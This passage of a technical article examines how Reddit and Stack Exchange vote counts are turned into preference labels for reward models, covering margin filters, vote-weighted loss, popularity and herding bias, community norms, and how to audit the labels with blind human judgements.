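| Benchmark | Lead of 1–2 votes | Lead of 3–5 | Lead of 6–10 | Lead of 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 63.1 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| PPE-Objective | 59.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| RMB | 73.8 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 79.9 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| RM-Bench | 75.2 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 71.1 |

They concluded that the vote difference doesn't matter much, and the averages support this, since all four buckets fall between 70.3% and 71.3%. But within those averages, RewardBench accuracy rises from 79.9% in the narrowest bucket to more than 85% in the two widest, while RM-Bench accuracy falls from 75.2% to 71.1%. The results have no error bars, so some of this may be noise. Wide margins may also teach a model somewhat different things from narrow ones.

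Wang and colleagues disagree with Stanford less than it seems, because they measured margins by the difference in votes, while Stanford used the ratio. If one answer has 3 votes and another has 1, the ratio of 3 easily passes Stanford's threshold, but the difference of 2 puts the pair in Wang and colleagues' narrowest bucket. A pair with 200 and 150 votes has a ratio of only 1.33 but falls in their widest bucket. Most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than ten votes, so the narrowest bucket probably contains many pairs that Stanford would have kept.

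Stanford also changed two things at once, so the improvement could have come from the cap of five pairs per post and not from the ratio. Stanford tested its model on other votes from the same cooking subreddit, whereas Wang and colleagues used benchmarks from outside the forum. Leaving out pairs with similar scores might help a model predict Reddit votes without making it any better at judging answers.

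SHP's pairs had already passed the timestamp rule, but Wang and colleagues did not control for time, so some of their widest margins may also partly reflect one response having had longer to collect votes.

This evidence only weakly supports any fixed threshold. It is safer to publish both scores with every pair and let users set their own threshold, as SHP does. To find out whether a threshold helps, a builder should vary it separately from the cap and test the results on deliberate judgements.

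A ratio doesn't reflect how many votes it rests on. SHP-2 includes a pair from a Stack Exchange site for academics, about whether to admit to having reviewed someone's paper, in which an answer with 5 votes beats one with 2. The ratio is 2.5, the same as for 30 votes against 12. A ratio is also meaningless when one score is negative (5 divided by −2 is −2.5), so Stack Exchange data that include answers with negative scores need a difference in votes instead.

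Whatever the threshold, overall accuracy on the test set depends heavily on how many pairs have close scores. Stanford recommends reporting accuracy at each score ratio, because preferences are easier to predict when the ratio is large.

Wang and colleagues also filtered pairs by content, using an existing reward model to score both answers and removing the pairs it ranked differently from the voters. This improved results on every benchmark for data from Quora, another question-and-answer site, but for Stack Exchange it made a notable difference only on PPE-Objective. They attribute the contrast to Stack Exchange's stricter quality control. The filter has a drawback that benchmarks may not reveal, because it discards the human judgments that differ from the model's ranking, and those judgments may be part of the reason for using votes.

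### Hard labels or vote-weighted ones

Another option is to keep the pairs with close scores but give them weaker labels. An ordinary preference pair has a *hard label*, which records only which response won, so the training loss is the same whether it won by one vote or a thousand. Cho and colleagues illustrate the problem with a baking thread about cutting the sugar in recipes. A comment explaining how sugar balances the rich ingredients in a cheesecake scored 101. Two comments from people who routinely cut the sugar to taste other flavours scored 15 and 14, and a fourth comment scored 9. A hard label treats the pair scoring 15 and 14 the same as the pair scoring 101 and 9.

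Their method, vote-based preference optimization (VPO), estimates how likely the first response is to be the better one:

$$p = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two scores, and $c$ acts as a number of imaginary votes added to each side. The larger $c$ is, the more real votes it takes to move $p$ away from 50%. The formula is the posterior mean of a Bayesian model that has a symmetric prior over the two responses and treats each vote as a choice of one over the other. Cho and colleagues set $c$ to 1.

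The loss then uses $p$ in place of certainty. If $\Delta$ is the first response's reward minus the second's, the loss is

$$-\big[\,p\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big].$$

With $p = 1$ this is the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap grows, so a model can always reduce it by becoming more confident. With $p$ below 1 the loss has a minimum where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, which means a gap of

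$$\Delta = \ln\frac{v_1 + c}{v_2 + c}.$$

Apart from the added $c$, this is the logarithm of the score ratio. VPO is therefore a gradual version of Stanford's ratio filter, with a small target gap in reward for pairs that the filter would drop.

| Scores | $p$ with $c = 1$ | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 101 and 9 | 0.91 | 2.32 |
| 30 and 12 (C over B) | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 14 and 9 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
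| 15 and 14 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

Cho and colleagues tested VPO by training two language models on SHP. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers with the same model's answers from before preference training. On 805 general prompts from AlpacaFarm, Pythia 2.8B won 57.1% of comparisons after vote-weighted DPO and 55.9% after ordinary DPO. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation they report for each figure, about 1.5 points.

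The improvement over ordinary DPO was much larger for LLaMA 7B, but most of it came from not treating Reddit labels as certain. Ordinary DPO made the model considerably worse and won only 32.7%, while vote-weighted DPO won 55.4%. A variant of DPO that assumes a 30% chance of error in every label, whatever the scores, won 52.1%, so the vote counts added about three points. The votes may matter more for Pythia, where the same variant cut the win rate to 49.6%.

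The formula treats scores of 101 and 9 as though 110 people had each chosen between the two comments, but Reddit's voters never make that choice. It also uses Reddit's displayed scores, so a comment with 100 upvotes and 90 downvotes counts as 11, the same as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes. A probability of 0.91 is therefore better understood as a sensible weight for the pair than as the share of people who would prefer the first comment.

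Giving more weight to pairs with large vote leads also gives more weight to other traits the winning answers share, such as length. In SHP, Cho and colleagues found that answers that won by a large margin were about 15% longer on average than those that won by a small one, and models trained with VPO wrote longer answers than those trained without it.

### Labels for single comments

Some training methods need a score for each comment on its own. Raw votes are a poor choice because an average comment in a huge subreddit can outscore an excellent one in a small subreddit. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by using only the sign of the vote count. They trained a language model on 4 million Reddit comments with a reward of 10 for a positive count and 0 for a negative one.

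This removes differences in subreddit size, but it also gives a comment with 2 upvotes the same reward as one with 2,000. Snell and colleagues acknowledge other ways to adjust for size. One is to rank each comment among the replies to the same post, which Gao and colleagues did for one of their simpler baselines. Preference pairs mostly avoid the size problem because both comments come from the same post.

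Askell and colleagues used good and bad labels for a different purpose, to help what a reward model learns from forums transfer to other data. They turned each pair in which A was preferred to B into two new pairs. The first contains A twice, once labeled "good" and once labeled "bad", and the model has to score the "good" version higher. The second contains B with the same two labels, and the model has to score the "bad" version higher. The model no longer compares A with B directly and learns only that A is good and B is bad.

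After this change, reward models did about 5 percentage points better when later trained on 500 pairs of another kind, and about 2 points better with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained on full rankings learns the forum's exact order and then has to unlearn it. To test this, they put 676 invented symbols in a random order and trained models first on a scrambled version of that order, then on the correct one. The more scrambled the first version was, the more slowly the models learned the correct order. Models that had first learned only which symbols belonged in the top half did about as well as those that started from a moderately scrambled order. Coarse labels are therefore a reasonable choice when a builder expects the forum's ranking to differ substantially from later judgements, and less useful when the two are close.

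## Popularity bias: visibility, timing and herding

A comment can outscore a better one simply because more people saw it. Its expected number of upvotes is

$$E[\text{upvotes}] = \text{views} \times P(\text{upvote} \mid \text{seen}).$$

If 1,000 people see comment X and 3% upvote it, while 300 see comment Y and 6% upvote it, X gets 30 votes and Y gets 18. Y's upvote rate is twice X's, but a dataset built on raw scores would mark X as preferred. Reddit shows comments' scores but not their view counts, so the dataset's builder can't directly detect the mistake.

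Over a comment's lifetime the formula becomes a sum:

$$E[\text{upvotes}] = \sum_t V_t \, q(s_t)$$

Here $V_t$ is the number of people who see the comment in period $t$, $s_t$ is the score they see beside it, and $q$ is the chance that one of them upvotes it. A comment near the top of the page has a larger $V_t$, and an early comment collects votes over more periods. Both lead to *visibility bias*, an advantage in votes that comes from more people seeing the comment. *Herding* is the influence of votes already on display, which makes $q$ depend on $s_t$. If the number of views is known, dividing votes by views can correct for visibility bias but doesn't remove herding, which changes what people do after they have seen the comment.

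Small differences in visibility can have large effects on vote counts. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) studied Hacker News, where programmers share and vote on articles, and selected links that entered the main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes, within 30 minutes of submission. Whether such a link started on the first or second page depended mostly on what else people had posted that day. Links that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second.

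### Experiments with random votes

A comment with a high score may attract more upvotes because of the score or because it is good. To separate these explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, worked with a news site similar to Reddit to randomly assign 101,281 comments an artificial first upvote, an artificial first downvote or neither. Over five months, readers viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times (UPI, 2013), so at most about 3% of views led to a vote.

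The artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. An artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting it, and the two roughly cancelled out. In his summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) writes that the effect came partly from more people voting and partly from changed opinions.

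According to MIT News, herding appeared in the politics, business, and culture and society categories, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". A subreddit such as changemyview may therefore have more herding than askengineers, though results from one site are weak evidence for that.

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked a new post and a new comment every two minutes and gave each an upvote, a downvote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. They recorded the scores four days later and subtracted their own vote.

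| | Effect of one upvote on the final score | Effect of one downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site (Muchnik and colleagues) | +25% | No significant net effect |
| Reddit posts (Glenski and Weninger) | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments (Glenski and Weninger) | No significant change in the average | −37% |

The two experiments found nearly opposite results for comments, probably because the sites ordered comments differently. The news site listed them by time, so an extra vote couldn't change a comment's position on the page, and the 25% probably reflects mostly herding. Reddit sorts comments by votes and, at the time, showed only the top 200 by default. Glenski and Weninger suggest that a single downvote could push a new comment in a long thread out of sight, but they couldn't check this because they didn't record where comments appeared on the page.

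Their comment results need some caution. Each treatment was supposed to be equally likely, but the groups contain 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted comments and 28,952 controls, which is far more uneven than chance would produce. (The paper's introduction gives the total as 128,316 instead of 96,486, the sum you get if you count the downvoted group twice.) Tests that compare whole distributions instead of averages also found that the upvotes had some effect. Still, if a single early downvote can lower a comment's score by anything like a third, some preference pairs will have the wrong winner for reasons unrelated to the text.

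### Position and length on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange lists answers by score, so it has the same feedback between votes and position. In *The myopia of crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017) studied nearly 35 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. They used regression to predict which answer a user would vote for or accept, based on features such as the answer's place on the page, its length and its author's reputation.

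In the study's 2016 preprint, the strongest predictors were an answer's position and its share of all the words on the page, and both became stronger as the number of answers grew from 2 to 20. The author's reputation and the answer's readability mattered little. Word count itself had a slightly negative effect, so users seem to have favoured answers that were long relative to their rivals rather than long answers in general.

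Askers relied on position and word share even more than voters did, which weakens the case for treating the accepted answer as the more careful judgement. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before. So a formula that adds an acceptance bonus to the vote count, as Askell and colleagues' does, counts some of the asker's opinion twice.

These are correlations, and good answers do tend to rise to the top. People who vote late, when there are many answers, may also be less careful than early voters. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, avoided part of this problem by studying a change made in August 2009, when Stack Exchange began listing answers with equal scores in random order instead of oldest first. On Stack Overflow, the older of two tied answers was up to 30% more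 likely to get the next vote when the site always listed it first than when the order was random.

They also paid people to choose the most correct answer to questions from a site for English learners. One group saw the answers in random order, with invented scores that descended down the list. With eight answers, 68% of this group's choices came from the top half of the list. With two, its choices matched real Stack Exchange votes almost exactly, even though only the real order reflected earlier voters' opinions.

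Once Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman controlled for position, the invented scores had no significant effect, which seems to contradict Muchnik and colleagues. But the scores determined the order, so the experiment couldn't fully separate the effect of score from that of position. The researchers also told participants to find the correct answer, while someone scrolling through a news site may be more willing to follow the crowd.

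### How closely popularity follows quality

Stoddard provides the best evidence that votes are informative anyway. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if equal numbers of people saw it, with no score on display. To estimate this, he recorded the positions and votes of links on Hacker News and several subreddits every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. In the simplest version of his model, the expected number of votes in each interval is

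$$e^{p + q} = e^{p} \times e^{q},$$

where $p$ depends on the link's position and $q$ on the link itself. This is the exposure formula again, with $e^p$ standing in for views. The full version adds terms for the link's age and displayed score.

He checked the method on data from MusicLab, an earlier experiment in which some participants saw songs ranked by downloads and others saw them in random order without download counts. Using only data from the ranked groups, the model predicted the songs' relative popularity in the random group well.

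The correlation between estimated quality and final score ranged from 0.54 in the worldnews subreddit to 0.80 on Hacker News. Few mediocre articles became very popular. Under the standard assumption that the quality and score rankings are related as in a bivariate normal distribution, the higher-scored of two random articles is also the better one about 69% to 80% of the time. This is much better than chance, but 20% to 31% of preference pairs would still have the wrong label.

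Comments may do worse than the links Stoddard studied. He had to leave out links that disappeared too quickly to measure, and only 1,500 of the roughly 5,000 links posted to Hacker News during his study reached the main ranking. Good links can also get another chance when someone reposts them, but hardly anyone reposts an overlooked comment. A study by Gilbert, cited in *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), found that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them.

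### What the timestamp rule removes and what it leaves

The timestamp rule, which allows only the newer of two comments to be labelled preferred, addresses the older comment's head start. If both are equally visible once both exist, the newer one must have had fewer views, so if it still has more votes, readers were probably more likely to upvote it. This is a good argument, but posting times don't guarantee that the newer comment had fewer views.

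Suppose Y, the comment that 6% of readers upvote, appears at 10:00. By noon, 100 people have seen it, and 6 have upvoted it and 2 downvoted it. X appears at 11:30, and its first few voters all upvote it. Reddit's default order depends on the share of upvotes, so X moves above Y. At noon the post becomes popular. X ends up with 1,000 views, but only 200 of the new readers scroll down to Y.

X finishes with 30 upvotes, and Y with 18 upvotes and 2 downvotes, a net score of 16. X is newer and has the higher score, so the timestamp rule marks it as preferred, although readers who saw Y were twice as likely to upvote it as readers who saw X were to upvote X. Reddit displays the scores as 31 and 17, a ratio of 1.8. If herding raised X's score by 25%, the average effect in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment, the ratio would be about 2.3. The false preference would then pass even Stanford's stricter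 filter, which requires a ratio of at least 2.

The late crowd alone would not have caused this error. If the newcomers had read both comments, Y would have kept its lead in views, and its higher upvote rate would have kept it ahead. The crowd gives the sort order at noon far more influence than anything that happened in the morning. This may be fairly common in SHP, since Stanford started from the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each subreddit, and such posts tend to attract crowds.

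Stanford acknowledges in SHP's documentation that, because of herding, the labels are not necessarily what users would produce if they voted independently. It thanks Stoddard for pointing this out.

The rule also selects an unusual set of pairs, those in which a late comment overtook an earlier one. In an invented example of 1,000 pairs, the early comment is better in 700 and the late one in 300. If a better late comment overtakes half the time and a worse one 10% of the time, the rule keeps 150 correct pairs and 70 false ones, so 32% of the labels are wrong. Early answers may well be better on some sites. Research cited in *The myopia of crowds* found that the first answers on Stack Overflow tend to come from users with higher reputations, which is a reason to be careful with SHP-2's Stack Exchange pairs.

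### Other corrections and their costs

**Matching on time.** Gao and colleagues paired replies posted within an hour of each other and let either one win. This avoids keeping only pairs in which the later reply won, but an hour is a long head start on a busy post, and sort order and herding can still affect the votes. Gao and colleagues recognised that some of these distortions could remain. To find out how the feedback related to people's preferences, they had five judges compare each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies without seeing votes or rankings.

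The window still leaves plenty of data on a site as large as Reddit. Of the 133 million pairs used to train DialogRPT, about 41 million compared votes. The others concerned the number of replies, the length of the discussion, or whether a reply was genuine. A smaller community might have few pairs left, especially if the builder combines the two rules by also requiring the later comment to win.

In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could distinguish comments in the top 5% of their subreddit by score from those in the bottom 70%. DialogRPT did poorly, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best models trained on individual subreddits averaged 0.74. This result is weak evidence on whether matching on time works, because the test used raw scores, with all their popularity bias. A model that had learned to ignore that bias would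 get no credit for it.

**Hiding scores.** Voters can't follow a thread's scores while moderators are hiding them, but Reddit still uses the votes to sort the comments, so visibility bias continues. Herding can also start as soon as the scores appear. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman propose that sites hide the scores and also show answers in random order at first. Early readers would then have to look through more bad answers. Only the site can make this change, so it isn't an option for someone working from an old dump.

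**Weighting by exposure.** A builder could instead divide each comment's votes by an estimate of its views. For X and Y, this would give 3% (30/1,000) and 6% (18/300), which puts them in the right order. Views are hard to estimate, however. A typical Reddit dump has posting times and final scores, but Stoddard's method needs a record of each item's position throughout the day. Under the free API's rate limit, a researcher could check at most 1,000 threads every ten minutes.

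Exposure estimates can also be wrong. For the news and pics subreddits, Stoddard's full model implied that links in positions 200 to 300 got more views than those in the top 50. The model apparently did not separate the effect of position from the effect of the displayed score, so he dropped the score term for those two subreddits. Dividing votes by a small number of views is also risky, because one upvote from ten readers looks like a 10% approval rate.

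Stack Exchange's data are better suited to this kind of correction. Its dumps give the day and order of each vote, and Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman used them to work out every answer's score just before each vote. A dataset builder could use the same method to count only votes cast while two answers were tied. Since August 2009 the site has shown tied answers in random order, so neither has a systematic advantage in position or displayed score. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman found about 2.8 million such votes on Stack Overflow after the change. Using only these votes would discard most of the data but come much closer to a fair comparison.

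### Reddit's AI answers

Reddit Answers, launched in December 2024, also affects which comments people see. It responds to a query with a summary of comments from across the site, including quotations and links. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) sent it 10,000 questions based on real posts from 20 advice and support subreddits, asking each question three times. They compared the comments it selected with others from the same threads.

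Score was the strongest predictor of selection. The median selected comment outscored 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for comments the system passed over. Selected comments also tended to be early, appearing a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. The system may not use scores directly, since high-scoring comments may also answer the question better. Either way, the advantages a comment gained from timing and position carry over into the AI's answers.

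The audit also found that voters and the system both favoured formal writing over personal experience. But score, position and timing accounted for only 37% of the system's tendency to pass over personal experience, so most of that tendency did not come from the votes. Voters slightly favoured toxic comments, whereas the system was less likely to select them than other comments with similar visibility. Preference labels based on the system's selections would therefore contain both Reddit's popularity bias and other preferences that voters did not express.

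Reddit Answers may also affect voting. Its links can send new readers to comments that already have high scores, and some of those readers will vote. Researchers can't tell from a comment's score and posting time how many of its votes came this way.

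## What voters and askers reward, and how to check it

If every reader of a thread saw every comment, in random order and with scores hidden, timing, position and herding would no longer affect the votes. The comment with more votes still might not be the more helpful one, because readers upvote not only comments that solve the problem but also jokes, opinions they share, stories that match their own experience, and whatever their community likes to see. The vote count is the total of all these upvotes, with no information about the reasons for them.

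Published work sometimes blurs the difference between helpful answers and upvoted ones. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used SHP to train models to give helpful answers. But they prompted the language model that judged the results to predict which answer would get more upvotes, and included in the prompt the fact that people also upvote answers for being interesting or entertaining. An answer could therefore win the comparison by being entertaining, even if it didn't help anyone.

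### Wording and community norms

Votes depend partly on wording. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) searched 11 million Reddit posts from 100 subreddits for wording that causes approval rather than merely appears in popular posts. They compared posts that scored in the top quarter of their subreddit with posts from the same subreddit and day that scored in the bottom half. They also controlled for the hour of posting and for the author's account age, recent activity and past scores, so that the habits of popular authors would not be mistaken for causes of popularity.

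Their results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread as probabilities. The sample had three low-scoring posts for every high-scoring one, so a typical post had a 25% chance of being in the high group, or odds of 1 to 3. Raising those odds by 43% raises the chance to about 32%.

| Change in the post (by one standard deviation) | Odds ratio | Chance of a high score, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
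| More of a broad prompt for discussion, less of a narrow request for help | 1.43 | 32% |
| Easier to read | 1.40 | 32% |
| More of its sentences are questions | 0.71 | 19% |
| More toxic | 0.95 | 24% |
| More tentative words, such as "maybe" | 0.97 | 24% |

The low scores for narrow requests are a concern for preference data, because many people want specific help from a chatbot. SHP's prompts probably lean towards discussion, because Stanford started from high-scoring posts. The penalty for tentative words is also a concern, since a model that learns to avoid "maybe" will sound surer without knowing any more. But that effect is small, and Goyal and colleagues measured it in posts, not in the comments that make up preference pairs. These estimates are causal only if the controls cover everything that affects both the wording and the score. For example, a post with a striking photograph might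 have short, readable text but win votes because of the photograph.

Subreddits differ in the kinds of comments they approve of. For the VASTU benchmark, Goyal and colleagues collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits about games, science, advice, politics, or questions and answers. They trained a model to predict approval from measurable features of the text, then measured how much each feature changed its predictions. Polite, supportive or agreeable wording raised predicted approval more than any other feature in the advice subreddits, but lowered it slightly in those about games, science and politics. Writing about oneself raised predicted approval in the advice subreddits, where personal experience is often the point, and lowered it in the science and question-and-answer subreddits.

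In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) looked for similar differences in 45 subreddits. They trained small models to recognise 19 attributes, such as humour, empathy and verbosity, and a larger preference model learned how much weight to give each one in each community. Verbosity got the most weight in AskHistorians, while sarcasm got the most in MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories about obeying a bad order to the letter.

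These profiles are plausible, but they describe the model's weights more than voters' reasons. The correlation between verbosity and preference was only 0.12 in AskHistorians and −0.06 in HighQualityGifs. Adding all 19 attributes raised average accuracy from 83.7% to 84.9%.

Voters judge fiction by its own standards. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) read 50 pairs of stories from the subreddit WritingPrompts, where users write fiction in response to a prompt. The winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, and many of the losers were dry or confusing. Some losing stories had grammatical errors, but these did not generally explain why they lost.

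### How predictable approval is

If voters mostly rewarded general quality, a capable language model should be able to recognise popular comments without special training. VASTU tests this by having models distinguish comments in the top 5% from lower-scoring ones. Its main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen top-5% comment above a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5.

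| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small text classifier, trained on each subreddit separately | 0.74 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned and shown the comment being replied to | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the subreddit's description and the comment being replied to | 0.62 |
| Ranking comments by how non-toxic they are | 0.45 |

Toxicity was almost useless for predicting approval. It scored 0.45, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing, but results varied enough between communities that the difference may mean little. With the simplest prompts, the language models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities valued. Goyal and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often dismissed short, witty comments as low effort and marked others down for swearing.

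The gap between trained and prompted models is probably smaller than it looks. The prompted models answered only "high" or "low", and a binary answer usually gives a lower AUROC than a graded score. Two of the models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, are also old for late 2026.

The 0.74 is also hard to interpret, because the comments came from different threads. A comment can reach the top 5% by being in a busy thread, and this may not be evident from its text.

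VASTU's results also only modestly support the conclusion that each community needs its own model. ModernBERT gained just 0.01 from separate training. Stanford warns that a model trained on one subreddit, such as askculinary, will do poorly on an unrelated one, such as askcarguys. That loss may come partly from different norms and partly from different subject matter. Training on all the relevant communities together seems to avoid most of it.

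Stanford's own reward model, trained on all 18 subreddits, ranks 72% to 73% of SHP's test pairs correctly, with a range of 65% to 80% between subreddits. Sidahmed and colleagues later reached 83.2% with a version of Google's PaLM 2, so the Stanford result is not the limit set by noisy votes. Neither figure measures how accurately a model recognises good answers, since a model also counts as correct when it predicts that voters will prefer a joke and they do.

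Suppose a reward model agrees with the votes on 73% of pairs, and the votes agree with careful judges on 65%. The model's agreement with the judges could then be anywhere from 38% to 92%. It would be 92% if the model departed from the votes only where the votes were wrong, and 38% if it departed from them only where they were right. If the two kinds of disagreement were unrelated, the figure would be

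$$0.73 \times 0.65 + 0.27 \times 0.35 \approx 0.57.$$

Training on many pairs can average out random noise in the votes, which raises the figure, but it doesn't remove systematic preferences, such as voters' taste for jokes.

A model that predicts votes accurately can also become much less accurate on later data. PrefPalette ranked 84.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o. (The paper's headline improvement of 46.6% is relative; the difference is 27 percentage points.) But after training on data from 2022, it ranked only 69.3% of pairs from January 2023 correctly. In the same test, a standard reward model's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 56.2%.

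The taste of these communities probably did not change so much in so short a time. The models may have learned topics or particular comments that appeared in both the training pairs and the ordinary test pairs. PrefPalette's accuracy was also above 90% in AskOuija, a subreddit where people answer questions one letter at a time, and it is unclear what would make a letter helpful.

### Popular, accepted and correct

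Stanford warns SHP's users that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, and notes that most comments cite no sources. AskHistorians is an exception because its strict moderators expect citations.

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) is the closest available test of whether votes match expert judgment. People with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject compared two answers to the same question from explainlikeimfive or AskHistorians, one highly upvoted and one with fewer upvotes, and chose the better one. These experts chose the answer with more upvotes 62.4% of the time on average across seven subjects. The figure was 80% in history and 77% in biology, but 50% in physics and 40% in technology.

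The differences between subjects are mostly too uncertain to use. There were only 65 of these pairs, with five in history and ten in technology, where a single expert judged them. Even the overall figure has a 95% interval of about 50% to 73% if each pair counts once. Xu and colleagues also didn't control for which answer came first, so the result applies to votes in general and not to pairs selected with the timestamp rule.

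Their experts explained each choice, and Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from crowdworkers in an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. The comparison is loose because the two groups saw different questions, but it fits the worry that people who don't know a subject judge answers by what they can see. For both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand, which ordinary voters can judge well. The experts also preferred answers by a 2022 version of GPT-3 to highly upvoted human answers 61.8% of the time, so a popular Reddit explanation is not a very high standard to train towards.

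On Stack Exchange, the person who accepts an answer has had the problem themselves, but they can report only what they noticed. For example, a programmer asks why their program won't connect to a server whose security certificate it can't verify. The first answer tells them to switch verification off. They add one line of code, the error disappears, and they accept the answer. Other people with the same error find the page and upvote it. An hour later, someone explains how to install the missing certificate, which takes longer but is the right fix. With verification off, the programmer's software will connect to an attacker's server as readily as to the real one.

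In that example, the asker and the voters both wrongly favored the insecure answer. Insecure code often runs normally, so neither the asker nor the voters get any sign of the problem. A formula that adds a bonus for acceptance would increase the insecure answer's lead.

Votes can also favor outdated answers. An answer that was right in 2012 keeps its votes and its tick after the software changes, while a correct new answer starts from zero. If the old answer has 900 votes and the new one has 40, a rule based on votes alone will prefer the old one. The timestamp rule would drop this pair because the answer with more votes was posted first, but it can't mark the new answer as better until that answer has more votes. For code, a dataset builder can run both answers with a current version of the software and check them with a security scanner, but most of SHP's subjects have no equivalent test.

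LitBench compares votes with other readers' judgements of fiction, where correctness isn't an issue. Fein and colleagues trained a reward model on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 78% of a separate test set. The best prompted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 73%. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the stories the reward model ranked first and last. The crowdworkers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%.

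This suggests that story votes partly reflect preferences other readers share, but the difference is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64. The test of the votes is also indirect, because the readers never saw the Reddit stories. The difference may be small because the AI-written stories were more alike, or because crowdworkers want different things from fiction than WritingPrompts regulars do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting the readers' choices, so accuracy on votes was a poor guide to accuracy on these stories.

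### A blind check of the labels

Anyone with a vote-based dataset can check more directly what its labels measure by asking people to judge a sample of the pairs without seeing the votes.

1. Group the pairs by subreddit and by score ratio, and draw some at random from every group. Take at most one pair from each post, so that one odd thread can't affect several results.
2. Hide the scores, posting times and usernames, and show the two responses in random order. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) does this in a comparison of AI-written answers with real ones from online platforms. Remove remarks such as "Edit: thanks for all the upvotes!" as well, since they give the result away. (A reward model can learn from these remarks too, so it is worth removing them from the training data.)
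3. Ask which response is more helpful, and separately which is more correct. Let people answer that there is no difference or that they can't tell.
4. Compare each set of answers with the votes, and report the results for each group as well as overall.

Annotators need to know the subject to answer the correctness question. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), most of the annotators were graduate students in computer science, and they struggled to assess answers about history or biology even with access to Wikipedia. They spent about two minutes on each pair. Xu and colleagues' experts took 15 to 30 minutes and earned $3.25 a question. At that rate, 200 pairs would cost $650, but the pay is low for the time involved. At the $400 an hour that recruiters now offer lawyers, 200 pairs from legaladvice at 20 minutes each would cost about $27,000.

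Suppose the judges find the voters' choice more helpful in 130 of 200 pairs, or 65%. The usual 95% interval is

$$0.65 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{200}} = 0.65 \pm 0.066,$$

or about 58% to 72%. The Wilson interval, a refinement that works better for small samples, gives 58% to 71%. So 200 pairs are enough to show that the votes beat a coin toss, but not to compare subreddits. If the pairs were spread evenly over SHP's 18 subreddits, each would have about 11, and a result of 65% in one of them would be uncertain by 28 points either way. Getting the margin down to 5 points takes about 350 pairs for every group that the builder wants to report separately.

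The overall figure also has to reflect the make-up of the dataset. If 70% of the pairs have a score ratio below 2 and the judges agree with the votes on 60% of those, and on 75% of the rest, the right estimate for the whole dataset is

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 75\% = 64.5\%.$$

A builder who sampled equal numbers from both groups and simply pooled the results would get 67.5%.

Whether 65% is good depends on how consistent the judges are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their own comparisons of AI responses after three days, and preferred the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Suppose each person has a stable preference in every pair and reports it correctly with probability $q$, with independent mistakes. Two sessions then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and setting this to 0.68 gives $q = 0.8$. Even votes that matched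 everyone's stable preferences would agree with such judges only 80% of the time. If the votes match those preferences in a share $a$ of pairs, the observed agreement is

$$0.8a + 0.2(1-a) = 0.65,$$

which gives $a = 0.75$. This is a rough correction from a small sample of a different task, and real mistakes probably cluster in the close pairs. A builder should have some of their own judges repeat some of their own pairs and use that figure instead.

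### Longer and earlier as baselines

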